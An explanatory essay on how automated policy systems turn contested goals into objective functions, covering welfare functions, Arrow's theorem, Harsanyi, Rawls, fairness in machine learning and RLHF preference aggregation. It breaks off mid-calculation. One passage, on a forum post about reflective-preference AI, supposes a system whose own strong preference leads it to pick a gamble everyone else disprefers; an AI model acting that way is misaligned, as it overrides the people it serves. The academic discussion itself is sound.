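# Specifying objectives for automated policy and decision systems when every option leaves some groups worse off

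## The problem and the terms it needs

Public bodies use automated systems to help decide who receives a benefit, which patients come first for a scarce treatment, how high a tax should be and which school a child attends. Many of these systems work by optimisation. People write a formula, called the objective function, and a program uses it to score the options. The option with the best score becomes the decision or recommendation. The best score is the highest one, or the lowest if the formula measures something undesirable.

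Political goals seldom come as formulas. They are often compromises between people who want different things, and the wording of a policy can leave the disagreement unresolved. The economist Diane Coyle, in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, observes that this vagueness is useful in politics but a serious problem for algorithms, which need a precisely specified objective. Sometimes the choice of objective matters little because the people involved want the same thing. In one of Coyle's examples, a bank and its customers both want to prevent fraud. Similarly, a doctor and her patient both want an accurate diagnosis. The choice is hard when every option leaves some group worse off, because whoever writes the formula also decides which group that is.

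### From a goal to a formula

Designers make five choices when they specify an objective function. They name the goal. They choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. They decide whose outcomes count and over what period, how to combine those outcomes into one score, and what limits to place on the program's search. They may make some of these choices by default, without noticing. Changing any one of them can move a loss from one group to another, even if the other four stay fixed.

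Coyle notes that officials could write eligibility criteria for pandemic business loans without settling whether the purpose was to save jobs or to get the money back. To automate the lending, they would have to decide, because the goal determines which firms come first. A system designed to save jobs would favor a struggling employer of hundreds, while one designed to secure repayment would favor a small, solvent firm and leave the struggling employer's staff to bear the loss.

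*Environmental policy in the context of complex systems* (2026) quantifies the same choice using an agent-based model, a simulation of many interacting individuals. An optimiser adjusted a cap, a consumption tax and a trade tax to pursue one goal at a time. With survival as the goal, 13% of the simulated population survived. With equality as the goal, the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality on which 0 is perfect equality) fell from 0.39 to 0.16, and survival fell to 1%. With welfare as the goal, the welfare score rose from 49.10 to 93.22, and 8% survived. These figures describe only one artificial society, but they differ because the goal changed.

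The choice of proxy can do similar damage even when everyone agrees on the goal. Maximilian Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, gives the example of software that matches unemployed people to jobs. Employment agencies consider using such software to maximise the share of proposed matches that end in employment. Kasy warns that if job seekers are also penalised for refusing a match, the system might steadily place people in jobs for which they are over-qualified, so that the placement rate rises while wages and skills decline. He presents this as a risk and gives no data from a deployed system. The same reasoning appears in a 1991 model by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, in which rewards tied to the measurable part of a job draw effort away from the part that nobody can measure, as when teachers paid by test results teach to the test. A better optimiser makes this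 worse because it finds more ways to raise the measured quantity by sacrificing the unmeasured one. According to Kasy, inferring the objective from people's behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, can correct the weights on quantities already in the data but cannot supply a missing quantity.

Designers must also decide whose outcomes enter the score. Kasy's candidates include citizens, everyone living in a territory, people in other countries, future generations, and animals. Leaving a group out gives its losses a value of zero. A transport plan scored only on residents' travel times ignores an extra hour for commuters from the next town. Losses that occur after measurement stops are also left out of the score. Medical researchers face this problem when deaths take too long to observe and they have to rely on an earlier sign such as blood pressure.

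Combining the outcomes requires two more terms. Utility is a number standing for how well off a person is under an option. A welfare function is a rule that turns everyone's utilities into one score for society, and Kasy writes it as F(V₁, …, Vₙ), where each V is the welfare of one of n people. For a small change in policy, the change in the score is a weighted sum:

dF = ω₁·dV₁ + ω₂·dV₂ + … + ωₙ·dVₙ

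Here dV is a person's gain or loss and ω is that person's distributional weight, the value of one unit of gain for them relative to others. Kasy points out that some models in law and economics weight everyone equally by adding up euros, so one more euro for a billionaire counts as much as one more for a starving person. Under that rule, taking 100 euros from a poor household to give 101 to a rich one counts as an improvement. *Social Welfare Functions*, a textbook section on AI safety, similarly criticizes cost-benefit analysis for relying on financial proxies for wellbeing and neglecting how gains and losses are distributed.

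Limits include the constraints on a system, the exemptions from it and the range of options it may consider. In Coyle's bail example, a designer can instruct an algorithm to predict reoffending while requiring that equal proportions of different groups get bail. If the number of releases is fixed, this constraint changes which defendants wait in jail. Exemptions matter as much as constraints. When the UK cancelled school examinations during the pandemic, an algorithm set grades mainly by matching each school's past results, which penalised the best pupils at schools with poor records. The designers exempted small classes because they offered too few observations, so affluent private schools with small classes escaped the downgrading. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used teachers' predictions instead. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power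 and Promise* (2026) takes the proposal that AI could end world hunger and asks whether the system may consider cancelling debts, changing trade treaties or redistributing food for free. Excluding debt cancellation protects creditors before the system optimises anything.

### Three options for 100 people

A small example shows how much the choice of rule can matter when nobody disputes the facts. A programme that serves 100 people is ending, and a ministry must choose one of three replacements. The people belong to groups A, B and C, and everyone in a group has the same utility.

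| | Group A (60 people) | Group B (30 people) | Group C (10 people) | Average | People better off than now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50 | 40 | 30 | 45.0 | – |
| Option 1 | 54 | 43 | 8 | 46.1 | 90 |
| Option 2 | 64 | 30 | 20 | 49.4 | 60 |
| Option 3 | 44 | 42 | 34 | 42.4 | 40 |

The least controversial test of a change is whether it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. None of the three replacements passes, because option 1 takes 22 points from each member of group C, option 2 takes 10 from everyone in B and C, and option 3 takes 6 from everyone in A. Nor is any replacement a Pareto improvement on another, so all three lie on the Pareto frontier, the set of options from which no Pareto improvement is possible. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, part of an economics textbook, warns that the Pareto criterion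 does not rank the options on the frontier and that some of them can be very unfair. For example, a distribution of food that leaves some people starving is on the frontier as long as the people who get the food enjoy every portion at least a little.

A ministry therefore needs a further rule to decide. The utilitarian rule, which picks the highest total or average, selects option 2. Maximin, which picks the option whose worst-off group does best, selects option 3, where that group scores 34, compared with 20 and 8 in the other options. A rule that picks the option with the most people better off than they are now selects option 1, where 90 out of 100 gain. Each rule has a respectable defence, and each leaves a different set of people worse off.

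The count of 90 measures majority satisfaction, the share of people who prefer an option to a stated alternative. The result depends heavily on the alternative. If the 100 people vote directly between options 1 and 2, option 2 wins by 70 to 30, because group A prefers 64 to 54 and group C, which does badly either way, prefers 20 to 8. Option 2 also beats option 3, by 60 to 40. This makes it what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the Condorcet winner, an option that no other option defeats in a pairwise majority vote. One official could truthfully announce that option 2 wins every vote, and another that option 1 leaves 90% of people better off than they are under a programme that is about to end.

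Votes also ignore how much each person stands to gain or lose. Option 1 beats option 3 by 90 to 10. Each of the thirty members of group B in that majority gains only one point (43 instead of 42), while each of the ten members of group C loses 26. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the argument for majority rule as a way to maximise total utility assumes all voters have equal stakes.

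Distributional weights can express a concern for group C, but the ministry still has to choose the weights. Suppose it adds up everyone's utility but multiplies the scores of group C by a weight w. Option 2 then totals 4,740 + 200w and option 3 totals 3,900 + 340w, so option 3 wins once w exceeds 6. At that weight, a point for a member of C counts for more than six points for anybody else. Option 1 doesn't win under any extra weight on C, but it does if group B has a weight above roughly 1.85 and A and C keep a weight of 1. Each option is therefore best under some set of weights, and nothing in the table is a reason to prefer one set to another.

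Averages and maximin assume that a score of 40 means the same thing for two different people. Pareto comparisons and votes do not need that assumption, because they use only each person's own ranking of the options. The economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved the best-known impossibility theorem about combining rankings, held that comparing utilities between people has no meaning. Amartya Sen replied that someone evaluating welfare, rather than counting votes, may be justified in using such comparisons.

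### Whose goal the system serves

So far the ministry has been free to choose any objective, but in practice the organisation operating the system has goals of its own. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) separate two standards that writers on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people want) often treat as one. Direct alignment means that a system pursues goals consistent with its operator's, whatever the effects on other parties. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account the welfare of everybody it affects. The standards differ in whether they count externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. If an association of group A's members ran the system in the example, recommending option 2 would fully meet the direct standard, and the 10 points lost by each of the forty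 other people would be externalities.

Social alignment permits some externalities. Korinek and Balwit accept that a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may be worth having, provided society would choose that balance. To define this condition exactly, they describe an ideal in which society ranks every option and runs the system itself, but they concede that no real society has a complete ranking. As a workable substitute, they propose a partial ranking made up of the comparisons on which people generally agree, and they regard rights as a common way of writing those agreements down. A system is then socially aligned if it never contradicts the agreed comparisons.

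This retreat is sensible, but it helps little with the three options. If the standard is unanimity, the partial ranking cannot order any two of them, because every pairing divides the groups. Korinek and Balwit suggest that near-universal agreement could extend the ranking. If 90% counts as near-universal, the extended ranking places option 1 above option 3, and group C falls to 8. Their examples of such agreement, saving lives and not discriminating against minorities, protect people in C's position, but only because of what people happen to agree about. A threshold alone does not guarantee that protection. Where society is divided, they leave it to governance to resolve the conflict and establish a norm.

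Kasy's argument in *The Means of Prediction* (2025) starts by defining AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. Such a system has one objective, but the people it affects have many conflicting ones. Its actions therefore almost always produce winners and losers, and anyone judging the system as a whole has to weigh some people's gains against others' losses. Kasy argues that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy the system needs usually chooses the objective. He concludes that the people affected should have a say in that choice.

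Kasy's premise of a single objective holds in a modified form for systems built with several objectives, because what such a system finally does reflects a single trade-off between them. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) treats a decision-maker's losses and the unfairness of its decisions as two quantities to reduce together. Its method combines them using a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the priority of fairness. Varying the weight traces out the policies in which neither quantity can improve without the other getting worse, so people can see how large the decision-maker's losses would be at each degree of fairness. This makes the trade-off more open, but to act, the organisation must still settle on one policy, and therefore one weight.

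In his review of Kasy's book, the economist David Autor (2026) calls the shift from human against machine to human against human almost self-evidently correct, but notes that Kasy does not fully say whether his argument is about AI in particular or concentrated corporate power in general. Autor expects appeals to representative democracy to meet with "derisive eyerolls" given the current state of Western democracies, though he stresses that Kasy has more than elections in mind. Kasy's proposals include panels of citizens drawn by lot and liquid democracy, in which people vote on each question themselves or delegate their vote to someone they choose. These procedures would change who picks the objective, but would not by themselves protect a small group. In the three-option example, everyone affected has an equal vote, and the winning option, option 2, leaves forty people worse off than before.

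### Mistaken objectives and rejected ones

A harmful result can mean that the designers wrote the wrong formula, or that they wrote the formula they wanted and other people object to it. Korinek and Balwit illustrate both cases with a developer called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network, after which political polarisation rises. In one version, Mark is dismayed. His goal was too narrow and he had not foreseen the side effect, so the failure is one of direct alignment. In the other, he learns of the polarisation and does not change course. The system has achieved the goal he gave it, and the failure is one of social alignment. The model and its effects could be identical in both versions, with only Mark's response differing, so an auditor who examined only the code could not tell which failure had occurred.

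The remedies differ. Better measurement, testing and feedback can repair a mistaken objective, because the operator wants it repaired. An operator who is content with the results has no such reason to act, so pressure has to come from outside, through regulation, bargaining or a transfer of control. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that the second situation is the usual one. Critics who fault a social media feed for chasing short-term clicks at the expense of long-term engagement are objecting to a badly chosen measure. But a feed that maximised long-term engagement perfectly would still serve the platform's interest, and people who think it harms public debate would still object. Kasy gives other examples, including the monitoring of gig workers and the screening of job applicants for their likelihood of joining a union. He does not count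 cases, so his claim about frequency is plausible but unproven.

Real cases can contain both faults. The UK grading algorithm was partly a mistake. Ministers did not want to widen educational inequality, and Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned them if ministers had said in advance that they aimed to prevent grade inflation. Treating small classes differently could have removed some of the unfairness. But Coyle judged that holding each school to its past results fundamentally conflicted with treating each pupil on merit. As long as schools were held to their past results, some strong pupils at weak schools were bound to lose, however good the programming was.

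## Welfare functions and the limits that theorems set

The utilitarian rule, maximin and a count of winners each pick a different option for the ministry, which might hope for a better rule that everyone could accept. In 1951, Kenneth Arrow studied in general whether such a rule could exist. He listed conditions that any acceptable voting method should meet and proved that no method meets them all. The result depends on Arrow allowing methods to use very little information about the people affected, and later economists worked out which rules become possible with more.

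### Arrow's theorem

A method in Arrow's sense takes one ranking of the options from each person and returns one ranking for society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his five conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the method works whatever rankings people turn out to have.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
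- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, society ranks x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single person whose strict preferences society follows whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: society's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two against each other.

Arrow proved that with three or more options, no method satisfies all five.

Majority voting can fail to produce a consistent social ordering, as it would for the ministry's three groups if they were equal in size. Group A ranks the options 2, 1, 3, group B ranks them 1, 3, 2, and group C ranks them 3, 2, 1. A and C would outvote B to put option 2 above option 1, A and B would put option 1 above option 3, and B and C would put option 3 above option 2. Whatever the ministry chose, two thirds of the people would prefer another option. The actual population avoids this cycle only because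 group A has 60 of the 100 votes and therefore decides every comparison.

One way out is to stop requiring the method to handle every possible set of rankings. The economist Duncan Black showed that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting always produces a ranking if the options lie along a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Votes on how warm to keep a building might meet this condition. But with three options, the condition requires an option that nobody ranks last. Here each option is ranked last by one of the groups, which is hard to avoid when the dispute is over who loses.

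Rankings also leave out most of what matters in such a dispute. If group C's score under option 1 rose from 8 to 19, C would still rank the options 3, 2, 1, so a method that uses only rankings would have to give the same answer. Arrow, who rejected comparisons of utility between people, deliberately left this information out. Late in life he accepted that voters could give grades such as "good" or "bad". Ranking options by their median grade satisfies all five conditions, reworded for grades, if people use the grades in the same way. In the example, though, the median is always group A's score, and the other forty people's scores could fall to zero without changing it.

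### What comparing people makes possible

Amartya Sen replaced the rankings with utility numbers and asked which comparisons between the numbers are meaningful. *On Weights and Measures* (Sen, 1977) treats ethical principles as limits on information, since each one excludes some kind of fact from consideration. The technique is to list the ways of rewriting the numbers that preserve everything meaningful, then require a rule to give the same answer after any such rewriting.

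Sen proved that Arrow's result still holds when the strength of each person's preferences is measured separately. *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Blackorby and Bossert, 2004) gives a short explanation. Independence means that a rule comparing two options can use only two numbers per person, one for each option. Multiplying by a positive constant and adding another constant can turn any two unequal numbers into any other two in the same order. In the choice between options 1 and 3, group B's 43 and 42 become 100 and 0 if the ministry multiplies by 100 and subtracts 4,200, while C's 8 and 34 become 0 and 1 if it subtracts 8 and divides by 26. B's gain from choosing option 1 over option 3 now looks a hundred times as large as C's loss. If nothing links one person's scale to another's, the new numbers are as valid as the old ones, so the rule can use only the order of each person's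 numbers, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

Allowing comparisons between people changes this, and the table shows which rules become available. It uses results collected by Blackorby and Bossert and others from Roberts's *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (2006). All the rules in the table except dictatorship treat people alike.

| What can be compared between people | A statement this makes meaningful | Rules that survive |
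|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "B prefers option 1 to option 3" | Dictatorship by one person |
| Levels | "Under option 1, C is worse off than B" | Maximin, and other rules that look at one position in the order, such as the median |
| Differences | "C loses more than B gains" | Utilitarian |
| Levels and differences | Both of the last two | Utilitarian, maximin |
| Ratios, with an agreed zero | "A is twice as well off as B" | Utilitarian, maximin, Nash and other power means |

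The entries for maximin include leximin, which breaks a tie between the worst-off by comparing the next worst-off, and so on upwards. Nash and the power means with negative powers also require every utility to be positive. Designers can use the table to check whether their data suit their method. Multiplying wellbeing scores requires a survey with a real zero, and averaging them requires one point to represent the same change in wellbeing for everyone.

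Roberts warns that comparing utilities between people allows fewer ways around Arrow's theorem than it seems to. Even when both utility levels and differences can be compared, adding the same constant to everyone's utility preserves every comparison, so a rule cannot treat a poor society differently from a rich one with the same gaps in utility. Doubling the gaps also preserves every comparison. If a rule rates utilities of 10 and 10 for two people as just as good as 8 and 14, it must also rate them as just as good as 9 and 12, and as 6 and 18. It therefore can't give inequality more weight as inequality grows.

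Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, noted that economists had studied only full comparability of welfare between people and no comparability, and developed the cases in between. His best-known illustration, which Roberts quotes, is that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the combined loss of all the other Romans, a judgement that doesn't require exact units. Sen's method allows the exchange rate between people's units to vary within a range and ranks two options only if the total favours the same one throughout. An official who is unsure about the units can therefore find out how much uncertainty the decision tolerates. If a point may be worth up to 1.8 times as much to one group as to another, option 2 still beats option 1, and both beat option 3. If the range widens to a factor of 2, the ministry can no longer rank options 1 and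 2, because doubling the weight on group B puts option 1 ahead. Beyond a factor of about 2.4, it cannot rank any pair.

Some economists reject even rough comparisons of happiness between people. Ng defends them in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, partly by using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to treat the smallest noticeable increase in happiness as a common unit. One difficulty with this unit is that people who notice finer differences would count for more.

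### A family of rules with one parameter

When utilities are positive and have an agreed zero, a few conditions narrow the choice to a single family. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, list them. The score rises when everyone gains. It doesn't depend on who holds which position. It changes smoothly, people whom a choice does not affect have no influence on it, and multiplying every utility by the same number leaves the ranking alone. The rules that remain all rank options by a power mean:

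W = (average of u^q)^(1/q)

Here u is a person's utility and q sets how strongly the rule favours the worse-off. With q = 1, W is the ordinary average, which is the utilitarian rule. As q approaches 0, u^q is approximately 1 + q·ln u, so W approaches the geometric mean, which is Nash welfare. As q goes to minus infinity, W approaches the lowest utility, which is the maximin rule. The distributional weight on a small gain is proportional to u^(q−1), so a person with half of someone else's utility gets the same weight as them at q = 1, twice the weight at q = 0 and four times the weight at q = −1.

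| q | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (utilitarian) | 46.1 | 49.4 | 42.4 | Option 2 |
| 0 (Nash) | 41.7 | 45.4 | 42.3 | Option 2 |
| −1 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 42.2 | Option 3 |
| Towards minus infinity (maximin) | 8 | 20 | 34 | Option 3 |

The choice switches from option 2 to option 3 at about q = −0.73. No value of q selects option 1.

Moving the agreed zero can change which option is best under Nash welfare. Suppose the ministry decides to start its scale at 18 and subtracts 18 from every utility. The utilitarian rule and maximin give the same choices as before, because the averages all fall by 18 and the worst-off group stays the worst-off. Under Nash welfare, option 1 drops out, because group C's value is now −10 and the geometric mean needs positive numbers. Option 2 becomes 46, 12 and 2, with a geometric mean of 22.5, and option 3 becomes 26, 24 and 16,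 with a geometric mean of 24.2. The choice therefore moves from option 2 to option 3, although nobody's situation has changed. The subtraction raises group C's utility under option 3 from 1.7 to 8 times its utility under option 2.

Blackorby and Bossert describe another family, the Kolm-Pollak rules, that avoids this problem. These rules, named after the economists Serge-Christophe Kolm and Robert Pollak, maximise −Σe^(−γu), where a larger γ gives more weight to the worse-off. In the example they switch to option 3 at a γ of about 0.043, wherever the zero lies. However, they depend on the size of the unit. If the ministry doubled every score, they would switch at half that γ.

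### Harsanyi's case for the sum

Several rules remain, and choosing between them requires an ethical argument. The economist John Harsanyi gave two for the utilitarian rule. In one, a person chooses between societies, with an equal chance of being anyone in the society they choose. A rational person would maximise expected utility, which here is the society's average utility. Someone choosing between the ministry's options would have a 60% chance of being in group A, 30% in B and 10% in C, and would pick option 2.

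Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) shows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant, if three premises hold: each person chooses between gambles by expected utility, society does too, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone in it is. The last premise means that society's utility depends only on the individual utilities. If a coin toss decides between two options, each person's expected utility is halfway between their utilities for the two options, and society's is halfway between its own. At other odds, both are averages weighted by the odds. A function of individual utilities that always preserves these averages must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

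Harsanyi's theorem does not set the weights, so equal weights must be justified separately, by appeal to impartiality and comparisons between people. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, which people arguing about a new policy often do not. Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, made the more fundamental objection that the utilities in the theorem represent choices between gambles and may not measure wellbeing. Suppose people are cautious and choose as if maximising the expected square root of their wellbeing. Harsanyi's sum then adds up these square roots, which favours the worse-off, and whether it counts as utilitarian depends partly on how the term is defined.

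A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, applies the theorem to a proposal that a powerful AI should pursue what people would want on reflection. The post considers the objection that such a system could harmlessly have its own preferences on matters nobody cares about. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B but the system strongly prefers A, and suppose everyone prefers C to D. The system must choose between two gambles. The first gives a large chance of A and a small chance of D, and the second gives the same large chance of B and small chance of C. Everyone prefers the second gamble, but the system will choose the first if its preference for A is strong enough.

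Diamond's (1967) comment on Harsanyi, *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, disputes the premise that society should choose between gambles by expected utility. Suppose two people have equal claims to one indivisible good, such as a kidney. Giving it to the first person and tossing a coin for it yield the same expected total utility, so Harsanyi's rule ranks the two options equally. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

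Valuing fair chances can make decisions inconsistent over time. Suppose the ministry applies the power mean with q = −1 to expected utilities. A coin toss between options 2 and 3 gives the groups expected utilities of 54, 36 and 27, and a score of 43.2, which is higher than the score for choosing either option 2 (41.0) or option 3 (42.2) outright. But if the coin selects option 2, the same rule then ranks option 3, or another toss, above it. The ministry must either commit to the result in advance or count the fair chance people have already had as part of how well they have been treated. Harsanyi's defenders regard this inconsistency as a reason to keep his premise. It is less troubling for a public lottery, where the organisers routinely commit to the result in advance.

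### Rawls's case for maximin

The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society (behind a "veil of ignorance"), but he denied that they could assign probabilities to the places they might occupy. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people choosing the terms of their whole lives, with no second chance, would secure the best possible minimum rather than risk an intolerable position to gain more than they need. Rawls intended this for a society's basic institutions and measured positions by goods such as income and opportunities, so applying maximin to the utilities in a single programme extends his view.

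Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions. Someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago would have to refuse the Chicago job because the plane might crash. Public decisions raise a similar problem. Suppose the ministry found a fourth option that gave groups A and B 100 each and group C 33. Maximin would still choose option 3, which would leave ninety people more than 50 points worse off each than under the fourth option, and ten people one point better off each.

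The dispute is about whether ignorance justifies assigning equal probabilities or none at all, and neither side has shown that its answer is the only rational one. *Rawls versus utilitarianism in the light of political liberalism* describes the outcome as a standoff, since the argument for maximin is not compelling, but the debate also shows that the plain sum is only one of many functions that morality might tell us to maximise.

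### Priority and equality

Many of the rules between the sum and maximin are prioritarian. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in his lecture *Equality or Priority?*, held that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off. He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. A prioritarian rule transforms each utility with a function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root or the logarithm, and adds up the results. Every power mean with a finite q below 1 ranks options in this way. The legal scholar Matthew Adler has developed prioritarianism into a method for evaluating government policy. He favours the power form, which requires him to find a meaningful zero for utility.

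The main objection to prioritarianism concerns risk. Suppose each of the 100 people can have a utility of 41 for certain, or a coin toss between 20 and 64. The toss has an expected utility of 42, so all of them prefer it. A prioritarian who sums the logarithms of people's final utilities considers the toss no better than a certain 35.8 and forbids it. Harsanyi's theorem implies that any rule giving extra weight to the worse-off must either reject some gambles that everyone wants or give up expected-utility reasoning for society. Prioritarians can answer that half of these people will end up at 20, and that their willingness to take the risk doesn't make that outcome any less bad.

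Prioritarians also object to valuing equality for itself, because strict equality can always be achieved by making everyone as badly off as the worst-off person. Under option 1, the ministry could eliminate all inequality by bringing groups A and B down to 8, which would harm ninety people and help nobody. Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. Egalitarians such as the philosopher Larry Temkin answer that equality is one value among several, so levelling down makes things better in one respect and much worse overall. Parfit found it hard to see how a change can be better in any respect if it is better for no one. Blackorby and Bossert draw on a similar principle from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who required that a socially better option be better for at least one person.

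The objection matters in practice because an optimiser will level down if doing so increases the value it is set to maximise. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *Welfare-based Fairness through Optimization*, write several inequality measures as objectives, including the negative of the Gini coefficient. Under that objective, giving everyone 8 scores higher than any of the ministry's three options. Chen and Hooker therefore recommend pure fairness measures only where equality is the sole concern.

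### Reading q through Atkinson's measure

A ministry that accepts the power mean still has to decide what a value such as q = −1 means. The economist Anthony Atkinson provided a way to read it in 1970. Find the utility that, if everyone had it, would be as good as the actual distribution. That is simply W. Atkinson's measure is the share of the average that society could give up to reach equality without being worse off by its own standard:

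Atkinson's measure = 1 − W / average

At q = −1, option 2 has an average of 49.4 and a W of 41.0, so the measure is 17%. Officials who choose q = −1 are therefore willing to give up 17% of the total under option 2 to spread the rest evenly. The measure is 29% for option 1 and under 1% for option 3. At q = 0, the measure for option 2 falls to 8%. W equals the average multiplied by one minus the measure, so an optimiser that maximises W cannot raise its score by levelling down.

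Another way to understand q is by how much loss it allows when a small amount is taken from one person and given to another who is half as well off. At q = 1 the transfer is worthwhile only if nothing is lost. At q = 0 up to half can be lost, and at q = −1 up to three quarters. The switch from option 2 to option 3 comes where officials would tolerate losing about 70%, a percentage people can debate without knowing the mathematics.

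Atkinson worked with incomes, which have an obvious zero. *Why ethical measures of inequality need interpersonal comparisons* (Hammond, 1976) shows that a measure of this kind still depends on comparing people, because without comparisons the only social orderings are dictatorial. When applied to incomes, q also combines two considerations. An extra euro usually adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's, and a society may separately care more about people whose wellbeing is low. A utilitarian who thinks wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income will use q = 0 on incomes while giving no one priority. Officials who apply a value of q from income statistics to utilities may therefore count the diminishing value of income twice.

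### Welfare functions in machine learning

Most research on fairness in machine learning compares groups, for example by requiring equal approval rates or equal error rates. Heidari and colleagues argue that such comparisons can miss how well off people are. In their example, model A gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8, while model D gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. A measure of equality alone ranks A higher, although D gives four people more and the fifth only 0.02 less. Their own measure ranks D higher, as does any power mean with exponent q above about −64. Maximin ranks A higher because its worst-off person gets 0.02 more.

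Their method assigns each person a benefit based on the gap between the model's prediction and the outcome the person deserved. In one version, the benefit is the prediction minus the true value, plus 1. The training program raises each benefit to a power between 0 and 1, averages the results, and minimises prediction error while keeping that average above a chosen minimum. Standard software can solve the problem efficiently because the constraint is convex, which roughly means that the search cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. In their experiments, raising the minimum reduced accuracy, but it consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates and often limited inequality between individuals.

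Heidari and colleagues credit Rawls with the reasoning, but a randomly chosen person maximising expected utility is a risk-averse version of Harsanyi's chooser. The minimum applies to the average, so large benefits for some people can offset very small ones for others. The benefit also measures error rather than hardship. In the version above, a poor applicant whom the model correctly refuses scores 1, the same as a rich applicant whom it correctly approves. If past discrimination has distorted the record of what people deserved, the measure will be distorted too.

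Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose working with people's actual gains and losses. In their post-processing approach, a model predicts, as accurately as it can, facts such as the chance that a mortgage applicant will repay. A separate program then chooses the decisions that maximise a welfare function within the bank's budget. Their in-processing approach trains one model to minimise prediction error minus λ times welfare, where λ sets the weight given to welfare relative to prediction error. Post-processing is easier to inspect, because officials can change the welfare function without retraining the model and see which loans change as a result.

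Suppose a bank can make one loan. The richer applicant has a utility of 60 without it and an expected utility of 63.3 with it, after allowing for the risk of default. The poorer applicant, who is more likely to default, would go from 20 to 21.9. The utilitarian rule favours the richer applicant, whose gain is larger. Nash welfare, the product of the two utilities, favours the poorer one, since 60 × 21.9 is 1,314 and 63.3 × 20 is 1,266. Chen and Hooker have this kind of result in mind when they say that a welfare function can favour disadvantaged applicants despite a somewhat higher risk of default. But if the bank's analysts had used a scale on which every utility was 100 points higher, Nash welfare would have favoured the richer applicant.

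Chen and Hooker say that designers need not decide which groups to protect, because maximising welfare tends to promote equity across all of them, but this depends on the welfare function. The utilitarian rule does not tend to promote equity where the better-off gain more from each unit of resources, and in the ministry's case it leaves group C at 20. Their stronger argument is that designers who use a welfare function have to state how they trade total benefit against its distribution. Designers who require equal approval rates do not, since the bank can equalise the rates by approving almost everyone in both groups or almost no one.

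## How votes and averaged preferences hide minority losses

A welfare function needs a utility for every person affected, but designers often have data only on people's choices. The simplest way to use this data is to count approvals. Like the votes between the ministry's options, this count doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. If each member of group C lost one point instead of 22, option 1 would still leave 90 people better off than now.

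AI developers train chatbots on large numbers of human choices between pairs of outputs. Their standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns these choices into a numerical score for each output. When the people giving feedback disagree, the score can rank outputs differently from their average utility, often in a way that disadvantages those with the most at stake.

### From comparisons to a trained system

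Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, set out the usual process. First, people see two outputs for the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Second, developers fit a reward model, which gives every output x a score r(x). They assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

chance of choosing x over y = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic curve. It gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when x is one point ahead and 95% when x is three points ahead. The fitting program looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Third, the developers train the system's policy, meaning the rule by which it chooses outputs, to do well on the score without moving too far from the original model:

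maximise (average score) − λ × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and λ sets how much the distance counts. Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. Gölz and colleagues show that, in their setting, this produces the same policy as training with a reward model.

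The Bradley–Terry model suits one person whose choices are sometimes inconsistent. RLHF developers fit it to many people's choices at once, usually without recording who made which choice. The resulting scores describe what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", whose tastes best explain everyone's choices together. If x wins 57% of its comparisons with y, the scores are the same whether everyone slightly prefers x or a bare majority strongly prefers it.

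### A majority that gains less than the minority loses

Suppose that 60% of people prefer output X to output Y by 3 units of utility, and 40% prefer Y to X by 6. Y is better on average by 0.6, because 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.6. Suppose also that each person's choices follow the logistic curve for their own utilities. Someone in the majority then picks X about 95.3% of the time, and someone in the minority about 0.25% of the time. X's share of the wins is

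0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.573

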